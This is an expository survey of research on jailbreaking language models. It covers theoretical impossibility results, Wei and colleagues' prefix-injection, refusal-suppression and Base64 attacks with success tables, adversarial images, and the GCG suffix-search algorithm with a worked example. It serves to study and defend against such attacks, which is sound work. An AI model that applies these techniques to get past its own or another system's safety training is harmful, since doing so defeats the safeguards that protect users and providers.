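Any distribution can be written as a sum of two others, so the equation $P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+$ is a weak assumption by itself. The strong assumptions are that the ill-behaved component stays bad after every possible prompt, even one that ends in a sincere apology, and that it remains distinguishable from the well-behaved one however long the text gets. Wolf and colleagues show that the proof still holds if the gap between the components shrinks slowly with length. If the gap shrinks so fast that the total evidence distinguishing them is bounded, the proof no longer guarantees a prompt that elicits bad behavior when $\alpha$ is small.

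As evidence for the mixture, Wolf and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal representations of Llama models. These separated desirable from undesirable statements with an average accuracy of about 95 per cent across 100 behaviours. This shows that the network represents the two kinds of statement differently, but not that its output probabilities are a weighted sum of two distributions, one for each kind. They leave it to future work to determine how far real models decompose in this way.

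Better support came in 2025, when *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* fitted a Bayesian model to experiments in which language models took on personas in five domains. In this model, examples in the prompt reweight the possible personas by likelihood, as in Wolf and colleagues' proof, while activation steering, which alters the network's internal activations, changes the prior. The fitted model predicted how many examples it would take for behaviour to change suddenly. This is relevant to many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a long prompt with examples of the behaviour the attacker wants. The results are good evidence that models sometimes update on their context roughly as the theorem requires, but they don't establish that every harmful behaviour has its own component that a prompt can reweight.

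### Can the weight reach zero?

If training could remove the ill-behaved component completely, the theorem would not apply. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, argue that standard RLHF can't do this, because of its KL penalty. Write $\lambda$ for the weight of that penalty, to keep it apart from Wolf and colleagues' $\beta$. Leaving out the pretraining term, the model that maximises the RLHF objective is

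$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

The exponential is never zero, so any harmful reply that was possible for the model after supervised fine-tuning remains possible after RLHF.

It may become extremely unlikely, though. With Meta's $\lambda$ of 0.01, a reply that scores one point below another of equal starting probability would be about $10^{43}$ times less likely at the training optimum. Real training stops far short of this optimum, and it only suppresses replies that the reward model rates as bad. Still, a probability greater than zero guarantees little by itself. If $\alpha$ were $e^{-100}$, an attacker would need at least 50 sentences with $\beta=2$, but only about five with $\beta=20$.

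A language model gives every token a probability above zero, so it gives some probability to every text within its length limit. Any ill-behaved author can therefore be assigned a positive weight in the model's distribution, if the weight is small enough. The important questions are whether $\log(1/\alpha)/\beta$ is smaller than the longest prompt the model accepts, and whether the $\beta$ condition still holds for that author. Wolf and colleagues note that limiting prompt length might serve as a guardrail.

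Su and colleagues also prove a jailbreak theorem. They split a prompt into a concept (what the user wants to know) and a query (how the user asks), and let the attacker change only the query. They consider whole replies, whereas Wolf and colleagues consider single sentences. If there are many more ways to write a harmful reply than a safe one, most of the possible distributions over replies lie in or near a harmful zone, so an attacker who can shift the model's distribution slightly is likely to reach that zone. But the theorem guarantees nothing when training has concentrated the model deep inside the safe region, which is what good safety training is supposed to do. It also assumes that the model can still produce harmful replies after alignment.

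The argument about the penalty led to a practical change. For harmful prompts, Su and colleagues penalised the model for moving away from how the starting model would respond to a safer version of the prompt. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, this reduced the average success rate over eleven kinds of attack only from 42 to 37 per cent.

### A prompt that exists and a prompt somebody can find

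Wolf and colleagues' basic theorem guarantees that at least one bad prompt exists, but an attacker might have no way of finding it. They also show that, if the likelihood ratio doesn't vary too much, most sufficiently long prompts drawn from $P_-$ will work. With their estimates for agreeableness, nine in ten such prompts would work at a length of five or six sentences.

The difficulty is getting text from $P_-$. Wolf and colleagues did it by fine-tuning a copy of the model to misbehave, but an attacker who can do that already has a misbehaving model and doesn't need the prompt. An attacker without the weights has to write the text by hand or get it from another model, and hope that it resembles some ill-behaved component of the target. This is sometimes easy, and Wolf and colleagues point to the jailbreaks in which users got ChatGPT to play a malicious persona. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt,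 however, attributed such successes mainly to competing training objectives.

Adversarial suffixes fit the theorem less well. The theorem's prompts are ordinary sentences from the bad component, and they work by accumulating evidence that the text comes from that component, whereas suffixes are usually gibberish. The Bayesian formula allows such strings, since only the ratio $P_-(s)/P_+(s)$ matters and it can be high even when a string is very unlikely under both components. But the proof gives no reason to expect them. The suffix attacks of July 2023 are consistent with the theorem's conclusion that some prompts defeat safety fine-tuning, but they are weak evidence for its mechanism.

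The theorem also concerns only the next sentence. A model might write one bad sentence and then refuse, or agree to a request and then supply nothing useful. Wolf and colleagues note that the unit could be a paragraph instead, with different values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but they did not measure those values.

### Filtering by meaning

If a model can't be trusted to refuse, its provider can add a filter that blocks harmful inputs or outputs. In July 2023, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argued in *LLM Censorship* that no such filter can be complete if it judges text by its meaning. They distinguished semantic rules, such as "no instructions for illegal acts", from syntactic rules, such as "none of the words on this list".

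Their first argument uses Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in computability theory. It states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Since language models can write programs, no filter can correctly identify every harmful one. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and bounded inputs, but they point out that malware detection is still hard in practice.

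The second argument does cover bounded text. A user can ask the model to encode its reply in a way that the user can reverse. The encoded version of a forbidden text is as harmful as the original to anyone who can decode it, so a consistent provider must forbid it too. Suppose a model can produce only four texts, A, B, C and D, and the provider forbids D. If the user tells the model to swap A and D, an output of A might be an ordinary A or a disguised D, and nothing in the text shows which. The provider therefore has to forbid A, and by the same reasoning B and C. Glukhov and colleagues prove more generally that if the model can carry out any reversible transformation, and the provider doesn't know which one is in use, the provider must permit everything or nothing.

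No provider would adopt this standard, because it would forbid a soup recipe on the grounds that the recipe might be code for something else. The result also assumes that the filter sees only the output, and Glukhov and colleagues concede that it doesn't cover a filter that also examines the user's instructions. It doesn't apply directly to a model's own refusals either, since a model that encodes a text has received the instruction to do so.

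Glukhov et al. also describe mosaic prompting, an attack that needs no code. A user asks for several harmless pieces in separate conversations and assembles them into something harmful, such as a malicious program built from innocent functions. Each output is acceptable by itself, so even a perfect judge of single outputs would let them all through. The attack works only for users who already know how the pieces fit together. Glukhov et al. conclude that providers should treat this as a computer security problem and rely on measures like access control and user monitoring, which don't require perfect detection.

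*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with cryptography. It uses time-lock puzzles, messages that are quick to seal but take a set amount of computation to open. An attacker seals a harmful request in a puzzle and sends it as a prompt. The model runs long enough to open the puzzle, but a much faster filter can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. This matters in practice because providers want filters to use less computation than the models they guard.

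The proof shows that such models can be built, but not that any existing chatbot is one, and Ball and colleagues admit that their construction is contrived. They argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often preceded real ones, as with the flaw that attackers exploited in 2016 to steal more than 60 million dollars from Ethereum smart contracts. Their result about output filters holds even when the filter runs for longer than the model, but it concerns cases where the harm is hard to recognise, so it doesn't cover a filter looking for plain bomb-making instructions.

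Ball and colleagues infer that safety has to come from inside the model. Wolf and colleagues had found that fixed, fine-tuned weights were not enough, and recommended controlling the model's internal activations while it runs. Each set of theorems shows that one kind of protection can't be guaranteed to work, but none shows that several imperfect protections together would fail often.

### Repeated tries and escape directions

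Drawing several replies raises the success rate in the mixture picture too. In the worked example, a five-sentence prompt gives the ill-behaved component a weight of 2.2 per cent, and a hundred independent replies have an 89 per cent chance of including at least one from that component.

*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) works out how the success rate grows with the number of replies $k$. If $q$ is the probability that a reply to a given request is safe, the chance that at least one of $k$ replies is unsafe, averaged over requests, is

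$$\Pi_k=1-\mathbb{E}[q^k]$$

The growth depends on how many requests have $q$ close to 1. If $q$ were 0.9 for every request, the share of requests that had received only safe replies would shrink exponentially, to 0.5 per cent after 50 tries. If $q$ were spread evenly between 0 and 1, that share would shrink only as $1/(k+1)$ after $k$ tries, to about 2 per cent after 50, because a few requests would almost always get a safe reply. Earlier work had found this slower, polynomial pattern without an adversarial prompt. The 2026 analysis describes a change to exponential growth under attack, although the polynomial pattern persisted in stronger models. Better training may therefore make a model more resistant even when it can't prevent every failure.

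*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) offers an account closer to how suffix attacks work. It centers on refusal-escape directions, which are small changes to a harmful input that move the model from refusing to answering while it still interprets the request as harmful. Experiments on several models and attack methods indicated that adding tokens can expose such directions, which would help explain why a suffix works without altering the request. The theory treats the input as continuous, but text consists of discrete tokens, so an attacker still has to find tokens that move the model far enough in the right direction.

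## Experiments with hand-designed prompts

The theorems show that some prompts can defeat safety fine-tuning, but they don't explain why the prompts people invent succeed. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two causes in *Jailbroken*, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. They wrote new jailbreaks based on each and tried them on chatbots from OpenAI and Anthropic, without access to the weights.

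### Two proposed causes

Developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe. These aims are usually compatible. The failure called "competing objectives" occurs when a prompt forces the model to choose between refusing and doing something that its training to predict text and follow instructions strongly favours.

In what Wei and colleagues call prefix injection, a user makes a harmful request, such as asking which tools would cut down a stop sign, and also asks the model to begin its reply with a cheerful agreement. The instruction about the opening is harmless, and the model has learnt to follow harmless instructions. Once it has agreed, it is unlikely to refuse, because text on the web rarely goes from enthusiastic agreement to an apology, so it lists the tools. In a related method, refusal suppression, the user sets style rules that exclude the usual wording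 of a refusal. The model then starts its reply in some other way and tends to go on to answer.

Mismatched generalisation arises because pretraining covers a much wider range of text than safety training, so a model has abilities that its refusal training did not cover. For example, the stop-sign question can be written in Base64, an encoding that turns text into what looks like random letters and digits. Large models learn to read Base64 during pretraining and can follow instructions written in it. The safety data probably contained no such requests, so the model did not learn to refuse them. Wei and colleagues put ciphers, synonyms for sensitive words, translation into other languages and unusual output formats in the same category.

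### Models, requests and scoring

Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4, the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 in April and May 2023. Their main set of 32 harmful requests contained all 16 examples from OpenAI's GPT-4 report and 16 adapted from the red-teaming data of Ganguli and colleagues. The developers had used such examples to inform safety training, so the models should have been well prepared to refuse these requests.

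The experiments compared 30 methods, including the unchanged request as a control, several deliberately weakened attacks, and four popular prompts from a website where users shared jailbreaks. Each prompt received one reply, with the model always choosing its most probable next token. A harmless question whose answer was "unicorn" tested whether the model could still understand a request in each format.

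To check that the attacks were not tailored to the 32 requests, they had GPT-4 write a larger set. They removed near-duplicates and any request that GPT-4 or Claude v1.3 would answer without a jailbreak, which left 317. They tried only the three best methods on this set, and did not look at the requests until they had collected the replies.

Wei and colleagues labelled more than 5,500 replies by hand. They counted a reply as a success for the attacker only if it was both harmful and on topic. If the model neither refused nor answered the question, for instance by explaining how to make a bath bomb when asked about a bomb, they labelled the reply unclear. This test is stricter than counting any reply without an apology as a success. But the people who designed the attacks also labelled the replies, and they did not score how accurate or useful the replies were.

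### Results

The table gives the percentage of the 32 requests on which each kind of prompt succeeded.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged request | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Compliant opening | 22 | 0 | 28 |
| Neutral opening | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Rules that exclude refusals | 25 | 16 | 28 |
| The same rules, inverted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Request and reply in Base64 | 34 | 38 | 3 |
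| Only the request in Base64 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the reply in Base64 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| A popular role-play prompt | 75 | 0 | 97 |
| Strongest combination on GPT-4 | 94 | 81 | 3 |
| At least one of 28 methods | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The weakened versions, or ablations, test the proposed causes. If prefix injection works because a refusal seldom follows an agreement, then asking the model to open with "Hello!" should work less well, since a refusal can easily follow a greeting. On GPT-4 the success rate fell from 22 to 6 per cent, but with 32 requests this is a drop from seven successes to two. Even if those two were among the seven, only five requests had different outcomes, and if the opening made no difference, all five would go the same way by chance one time in sixteen. GPT-3.5 Turbo gives better evidence, with nine successes for the original opening and one for "Hello!". Claude v1.3 refused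 every request with either opening, so its results don't test the explanation.

The result for refusal suppression is clearer, because GPT-4 complied with eight requests under the original rules and none under the inverted ones. The inverted rules encouraged the model to consider apologising, which pushed it towards refusal, so the unchanged requests are a better baseline. GPT-4 complied with only one of those, so the difference is still large.

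Wei and colleagues concluded from the Base64 ablations that encoding the request mattered more than encoding the reply, but the numbers are too small to support this. Encoding only the request succeeded three times on GPT-4 and never on Claude v1.3, while encoding only the reply succeeded twice on GPT-4 and once on Claude v1.3. Encoding both worked much better, with 11 successes on GPT-4 and 12 on Claude v1.3. Wei and colleagues suggest that the first words of the model's reply help determine whether it refuses, so an encoded reply helps the attacker for much the same reason as a compliant opening. Their best-known example of mismatched generalisation may therefore owe part of its success to competing objectives.

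Simple attacks each succeeded on a minority of requests, but combinations of them were far more effective. Success rates were similar on the 317 held-out requests (93 per cent for the strongest combination on GPT-4 and 87 per cent on Claude v1.3), so it is unlikely that the attacks only suited the original 32. GPT-4 complied with 96 per cent of the held-out requests under at least one of the three methods, and Claude v1.3 with 99 per cent.

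The perfect score in the last row of the table assumes an attacker who can try 28 methods on each request and recognise a success. This is realistic for a person who wants one particular answer, but it makes the models look weaker than they do against any single method. On Claude v1.3, no single method succeeded on more than 84 per cent of the main set.

### Training against one kind of attack

Claude v1.3 resisted role play much better than GPT-4. Wei and colleagues reported that every role-play attack failed on it, but their results table shows that one of the four role-play prompts succeeded on three of the 32 requests. The other three prompts never worked. Under two of the four prompts, Claude v1.3 failed to answer even the harmless question about the unicorn, which suggests that it was reacting to the role play itself and not to what the user wanted.

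Wei and colleagues took this as evidence that Anthropic had trained specifically against harmful role play. The training evidently worked, but it did not protect the model from other attacks. A prompt that hid the harmful request among unrelated ones succeeded 47 per cent of the time on Claude v1.3, slightly more than on GPT-4. Developers can block a type of attack once they know about it, but the number of ways to combine attacks grows much faster than the number of types.

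The same evidence shows that a conflict between objectives doesn't always produce a jailbreak. Asking a model to play a villain creates a conflict between following instructions and refusing, and Claude v1.3 nearly always refused. It also refused whenever the prompt asked for a compliant opening. A conflict produces a jailbreak when training has not taught the model which objective should win in that kind of case. This is a gap in the coverage of safety training, much like the gap behind mismatched generalisation. Distinguishing competing objectives from mismatched generalisation is still useful for finding attacks, but it is less clear that the two need different remedies.

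### Rebuilding the causes in a small model

OpenAI and Anthropic had not published their models' weights or training data, so Wei and colleagues could only confirm their hypotheses indirectly. Nobody outside the companies could check whether the safety data lacked Base64 requests. Wei's group called for open replications in which researchers could examine the training.

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, reproduced safety fine-tuning in a small network. They used an artificial language in which every input combines a task with material to perform it on. Whether an input is unsafe depends on the combination, just as "design" is harmless with "cycle" but not with "bomb". They trained the network to carry out the tasks, then fine-tuned it to give a fixed empty reply to unsafe inputs.

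They could then create each cause deliberately. For mismatched generalisation, they gave some tasks a second name that never appeared in the safety data, like a request in a language that the safety trainers had overlooked. For competing objectives, they wrote inputs that asked for both a safe task and an unsafe one. Both kinds of attack worked, but the success rate for competing objectives depended heavily on how they constructed the conflict. With the same fine-tuning method, one version succeeded 31.5 per cent of the time and another 97.2 per cent.

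This shows that either cause is enough to produce jailbreaks in a network whose training is fully known. It doesn't show that they explain GPT-4's failures, because Jain and colleagues built the causes into their network themselves. Their findings about the network's internal activity are more informative. Fine-tuning had led the network to process safe and unsafe inputs differently, but successful attacks of both kinds produced activity that closely resembled that of safe inputs. The weight changes from fine-tuning hardly affected how the network processed these attacks.

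On this account, a jailbroken model complies because the part of the network responsible for refusing never responds, not because helpfulness outweighs safety. Jain and colleagues found a similar separation of safe and unsafe requests in Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models, which makes it more plausible that the small network is a guide to real ones. But the account conflicts with the 2026 theory of refusal-escape directions, in which a model moves from refusal to compliance while still representing the request as harmful. Different attacks may also work in different ways.

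### Whether larger models would be safer

Wei and colleagues argued that larger models and more data would fix neither problem. They traced competing objectives to the training objective itself. InstructGPT's RLHF objective includes a KL penalty and a pretraining term, so safety trades off against pretraining at any model size. They suggested that developers might have to build in human values from the start of pretraining.

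One step in this argument is weak, because the penalty is small enough to let a model learn to refuse every time on its training prompts, and Meta left out the pretraining term. The objective therefore allows a model to refuse when a prompt asks for a cheerful opening, but it doesn't ensure that the model will refuse on prompts unlike those in training. A larger network trained on the same examples might have the same gaps.

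The argument about mismatched generalisation has more direct support. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow instructions in Base64. It gave unclear replies to 91 per cent of the encoded requests and failed a question about unicorns in that format. GPT-4 could read the encoding and often answered, so its greater capability had created a new way to attack it. GPT-4 was still unreliable with ROT13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along, and 62 per cent of its replies to those requests were unclear. In one published example, a model misread an encoded question about unlicensed guns and recommended websites for fonts. Wei and colleagues expected later models to read such ciphers properly, which would add to the attack surface.

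GPT-4, the more capable model, was more resistant than GPT-3.5 Turbo to all four role-play prompts but more vulnerable to some other prompts. Two models are too few to separate the effect of size from that of safety training, which OpenAI had improved considerably for GPT-4.

Later comparisons across many models support the claim that size alone doesn't help. *HarmBench* (2024) covers six families of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and reports no correlation between size and resistance to jailbreaks within a family. The families differed substantially from one another, which suggests that training data and procedure matter far more. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern when it tested how steady the moral judgements of 15 models remain when they play assigned characters. Model family accounted for nearly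 all the variation, and size for none. This is only indirect evidence about jailbreaks, because the study measured moral judgements rather than refusals.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, studied a wider range of sizes, mostly using classification tasks and attacks that append tokens to the input. Without safety training, the effect of size depended on the task. On film-review classification, the attack almost always succeeded against the smallest model but less than 20 per cent of the time against a 12-billion-parameter one. On spam detection, a fifty-fold increase in size over part of the range made the attack more successful.

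With safety training, larger versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 chat models were consistently harder to attack on harmful requests. Howe and colleagues think this is because larger models learn more from each example of adversarial training. If attacker and defender both doubled their computation, the attacker still gained an advantage, but a smaller one against larger models. Howe and colleagues thought that attacking large enough models with this training might eventually take more computation than defending them. Wei and colleagues were right that scale alone is not enough, but scale may make further safety training more effective.

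Reward models, which score replies during RLHF, also don't necessarily become harder to fool as they get larger. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that among three reward models of one family, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust.

### Safety-capability parity

Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a principle they called safety-capability parity. A weaker model used as a filter can't recognise a harmful request or reply written in Base64 if it can't decode it, and human labellers may struggle with disguised text too. The gap between a model and its safeguards would widen if models learnt subtler ways of hiding content, such as concealing a message inside ordinary prose. The time-lock puzzles of Ball and colleagues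 later relied on a similar gap.

Wei and colleagues also expected models to help attack themselves. When they asked each chatbot to disguise a request in a way it could still understand, Claude v1.3 sometimes used Base64 without being told to, and GPT-4 wrote Spanish with symbols in place of letters. If models can find such disguises on their own, developers could also use the models to generate safety training data.

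Parity has some difficulties as a principle. A filter can block a message without understanding it, so a provider could reject all Base64. But this would shut out programmers who have legitimate uses for the encoding, and it would fail against messages that look like normal text.

Parity can also have two meanings. The first is that the safeguard must understand whatever the model understands. GPT-4's own refusals already met this standard, because the same network did the reading and the refusing, yet GPT-4 still answered harmful requests encoded in Base64, which it could decode. The second is that safety training must cover everything the model can do, which GPT-4's did not. This is much harder to achieve, since a developer would have to anticipate every ability the model acquires from pretraining.

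*SG-Bench* (Mou, Zhang and Ye, 2024) found that the gap extends beyond disguised requests. It tested 13 models on 1,442 harmful queries, first as ordinary requests and then as tasks that involved judging answers. Most of the models did well on the direct requests but significantly worse when they had to choose the better of a harmful and a harmless answer, or decide whether a given answer was safe. The paper attributes this to safety training designed for writing replies, and cites mismatched generalisation as a cause. The drop in safety is not a jailbreak rate, because choosing a harmful answer helps an attacker less than writing one. But it is a problem for anyone who plans to achieve parity by having a model check its own output or that of an equally capable model.

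However, Howe and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zaremba and colleagues which suggests that giving a model more computation when it answers reliably improves its robustness. This fits the idea of parity, because the model's reasoning ability then contributes to its safety as well as to its answers.

### The quality of jailbroken answers

Wei and colleagues remarked that jailbroken replies "often appear informative and accurate", but described this as anecdotal. Souly, Lu and colleagues examined this in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), using 17 jailbreak methods, including some from *Jailbroken*. Few worked on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo or the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, so they had to add a model whose makers had deliberately removed its safety training to get enough harmful replies to study.

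Souly and colleagues used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, newer than the one Wei and colleagues had attacked that spring. OpenAI may have trained the newer version against some of the methods, so stricter scoring may not explain all of the difference in results.

Some of the reported success of hand-designed prompts probably comes from counting replies that were of little use to the attacker. Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 replies for how well they served the attacker, then compared these ratings with those of automatic judges. A judge that only searched for refusal phrases overrated the replies by 0.48 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two further experiments by Souly and colleagues indicated that rewriting a prompt as a jailbreak makes the model less capable of answering it well, so an attacker who disguises a request may get past the refusal but receive a worse answer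 than the model could otherwise give. The hand labels in *Jailbroken* would have excluded off-topic replies, but not useless ones that were on topic.

Translating harmful requests into languages with little training data is a natural example of mismatched generalisation, since safety data is mostly in English. Earlier work had reported a 43 per cent success rate on GPT-4 for requests in Scots Gaelic, but when Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, the answers were generally vague or incoherent. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested translation into four such languages on three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The method succeeded in 96.0 per cent of cases when they counted every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, but in 2.7 per cent when another language model judged whether the reply was specific and convincing.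 Of the 50 replies they reviewed from one model, 31 merely translated the request back into English.

Nguyen and colleagues had not validated their stricter judge, so 2.7 per cent is not necessarily the true rate. The low figure also doesn't refute the idea of mismatched generalisation, which requires a model that can work in the language. Small models that handle Zulu or Guarani badly don't meet this requirement, just as GPT-3.5 Turbo didn't with Base64.

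Measuring only one reply per prompt can also understate how often a model fails. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-Chat 7B 100 times each, without a jailbreak and with a common software package's default randomness in word choice. For half of the requests, the stricter judge counted at least one reply as harmful. GPT-4's 3 per cent rate on unchanged requests came from one reply per request with no randomness, so someone who kept asking would probably have succeeded more often.

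## Experiments with automatically found suffixes on open models

Each jailbreak in *Jailbroken* came from a person's idea about why refusals fail. A program can search for inputs without any such idea, and by 2023 researchers had written several that did this for older language models. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, June 2023) tested two of them on chat models. Both mostly failed, but the paper gave good reasons not to take the failures as evidence of safety.

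### Old text attacks on a chat model

Carlini and colleagues wanted to measure a model's worst-case behaviour, so they did not imitate any particular attacker. For harmful output they chose toxic language, because a program can check a reply for words on a list. Each test started from a harmless conversation in a public dataset. The attacker could add up to 30 tokens to the user's message, before or after the question, and had to make the model produce a toxic phrase of one to three tokens. The chat template then added a marker, which the attacker could not change, to open the model's turn. ARCA, the stronger of the two programs, had originally been tested in a much easier setting, where the attacker wrote the text directly in front of the model's output.

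The three models were GPT-2, an older OpenAI model with no chat training; LLaMA, the predecessor of Llama 2, with no safety training; and Vicuna, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on replies from ChatGPT. The table gives the percentage of tests in which each program succeeded.

| Model | ARCA, tokens before the question | ARCA, tokens after it | GBDA, tokens before the question | GBDA, tokens after it |
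|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67 | 84 | 12 | 16 |
| LLaMA | 2 | 61 | 1 | 10 |
| Vicuna | 6 | 8 | 0 | 1 |

On LLaMA, ARCA did far better when its tokens came after the question, close to the start of the reply. On Vicuna it succeeded only 8 per cent of the time, and a few of the replies that matched the word list hardly count as successes. In one, Vicuna swore at the user and then said it was kidding.

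This could mean that fine-tuning had protected Vicuna, or that ARCA and GBDA were too weak to find inputs that would have worked.

### Test cases with known solutions

To separate these explanations, Carlini and colleagues built test cases that they knew had a solution. They took a fragment of Wikipedia text after which the model nearly always writes the same token, such as "Obama" after "Barack". They then searched by brute force, putting very many short strings in front of the fragment, one at a time, and recording the next token. Occasionally the model wrote a different token. For example, if the string opens a bracket before the name, the model may close the bracket. They used this rare token as the target, and the attack program had to find the string that had produced it or any other with the same effect.

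"Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?" (2023) tested two automated attacks, ARCA and GBDA, on puzzles with known solutions. The targets were rare, with about a one-in-a-million chance of occurring, and the attacker controlled between 2 and 20 tokens. ARCA solved 11.1 per cent of the puzzles and GBDA 3.1 per cent. With ten times as many tokens as the known solution needed, ARCA still solved only 30.6 per cent and GBDA 9.5 per cent.

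This considerably weakens the result on Vicuna. If a program finds a working input 11 per cent of the time when one exists, it misses the other 89 per cent of the time. It always fails when there is none to find, so a failure multiplies the odds that the model is safe by $1/0.89$, or about 1.12. Somebody who began at even odds would then put the probability that the model is safe at 53 per cent, or at 59 per cent if the detection rate were 30.6 per cent.

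The detection rate on Vicuna is unknown, because brute force took too much computation on any model larger than GPT-2. Carlini and colleagues argued that a program that fails on GPT-2 is unlikely to do better on an aligned model, which is plausible, but they could not check it. The puzzles were also deliberately hard, and ARCA had made GPT-2 produce toxic words 84 per cent of the time when its tokens came after the question. So the programs could find common solutions but missed rare ones. The experiment did not show that Vicuna had any working inputs to find.

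### Altered images

The evidence that it might came from models that accept pictures as well as text. There, an image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers of the same kind the language model uses for tokens. These lists can fall between those of actual tokens, so an attacker can follow the gradient by changing the picture in small steps, as with an image classifier.

Carlini and colleagues started from images of random noise and used projected gradient descent to make the model more likely to begin its reply with toxic text. They attacked three open systems, Mini GPT-4 (in two versions), LLaVA and LLaMA Adapter, and every attack succeeded, whatever question came with the image. When asked for a vile letter to a neighbour, one model wrote politely that it was not impressed with the neighbour's behaviour. With an altered image attached, it wrote a string of obscenities. The attack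 had no tight limit on how much it could change an image, but small changes were enough, and the smallest were for LLaVA. Carlini and colleagues describe LLaVA as ten times as vulnerable as the others, though the average changes they list differ by a factor of three to four and a half.

Mini GPT-4 contains Vicuna with its weights frozen, so the image attack tested the same fine-tuning that had held up against ARCA and GBDA. That fine-tuning gave no protection once the attacker was no longer limited to the embeddings of real tokens. From this result and the brute-force puzzles, Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack might also make an aligned model produce harmful output. They could not prove it, and the argument had a gap because an image can put the network into states that typed text may be unable to reach. They advised developers not to rely on alignment techniques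 that ignore optimised inputs.

### An objective made of a few words

Carlini and Nasr also worked on the paper that bore the conjecture out a month later. Zou and colleagues called their method Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. It keeps the user's request as it is and searches for a suffix $s$ that makes the model likely to open its reply with a chosen phrase $t$. For a request $x$, the quantity to minimise is

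$$\mathcal{L}(s)=-\log p(t\mid x,s)$$

This is the same negative log-probability that pretraining minimises, but the weights stay fixed and the input changes. The phrase $t$ starts with an agreement such as "Sure, here is" and then restates the request.

Zou and colleagues optimized suffixes to make the model begin its reply by agreeing to the request, even though the harmful content comes later. To target a complete harmful answer, an attacker would already need to have one, and the model might be much more likely to give a different answer. They also wanted one suffix that worked for many requests, and an agreement can open the reply to any of them, while a complete answer fits only one.

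Optimising for a compliant opening was enough because the model usually carried on from it. Zou and colleagues describe the model as switching into a kind of "mode" in which it goes straight on to the objectionable content. Carlini and colleagues had relied on the same effect when they targeted only the first harmful words of a reply. Wei and colleagues' explanation also applies here, since text that begins by agreeing rarely turns into a refusal. Their prompts asked for such an opening in plain words, which developers can train a model to ignore, whereas an optimiser can use any tokens that make the opening more probable.

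In attacks using images, optimizing for only the first token of the target reply had often been sufficient. Zou and colleagues found this risky in text, because a suffix can raise the probability of "Sure" by changing the subject. For example, if a suffix told the model to forget the question and tell a joke, the reply might well begin with "Sure" but contain nothing harmful. Restating the request in the target makes it clear that "Sure" is agreement to the original question.

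The loss is still only a stand-in for what the attacker wants, so experimenters have to judge the whole reply separately.

### Searching among tokens

The search starts with an arbitrary suffix and improves it one token at a time. With Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a suffix of ten tokens has about 320,000 possible single swaps. Computing the exact loss for every swap would take about 320,000 runs of the network to change one token.

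Gradients give a cheap estimate. The network looks up each token in a table, which is equivalent to multiplying the table by a list of zeros with a single one at the token's place. If the entries of that list could vary continuously, the loss would have a derivative $g_v$ with respect to the entry for each token $v$ in the vocabulary. Replacing token $a$ with token $b$ then changes the loss by roughly

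$$\Delta\mathcal{L}\approx g_b-g_a$$

One forward and one backward pass through the network give this estimate for every possible swap at every position. The estimate is often wrong because it assumes a small change, and a swap is a large one. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist promising tokens for each position. It then runs the network on some of the shortlisted swaps to get their exact losses, keeps the swap with the lowest loss and repeats from the new suffix.

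To see why both steps matter, suppose an assistant tends to decline requests for limericks, and the target opening is "Here is a limerick". The suffix vocabulary has five words (tin, moss, lamp, river, seven), and the suffix starts as "tin tin". With this suffix, the opening has a probability of 0.02, so the loss is $-\ln 0.02$, or 3.91. There are eight possible single-word swaps, and the search uses the gradient to shortlist two for each position.

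| Swap | Estimated change in loss | Exact probability of the opening | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First word becomes moss | −2.1 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| First word becomes lamp | −1.2 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| Second word becomes river | −1.6 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| Second word becomes seven | −0.9 | 0.03 | 3.51 |

"Moss" looks best by the gradient but actually raises the loss. The program scores the candidates exactly and picks "river", so the suffix becomes "tin river". In the next round, it computes new gradients and finds that changing the first word to "lamp" raises the probability to 0.6, for a loss of 0.51. Before "river" was in place, "lamp" had raised the probability only to 0.05.

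If a model always writes its most probable next token, a probability of 0.6 for the whole opening is enough for the model to write it in full. The opening's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, none of which exceeds 1, so each must be at least 0.6. No other token can then be more probable at any point.

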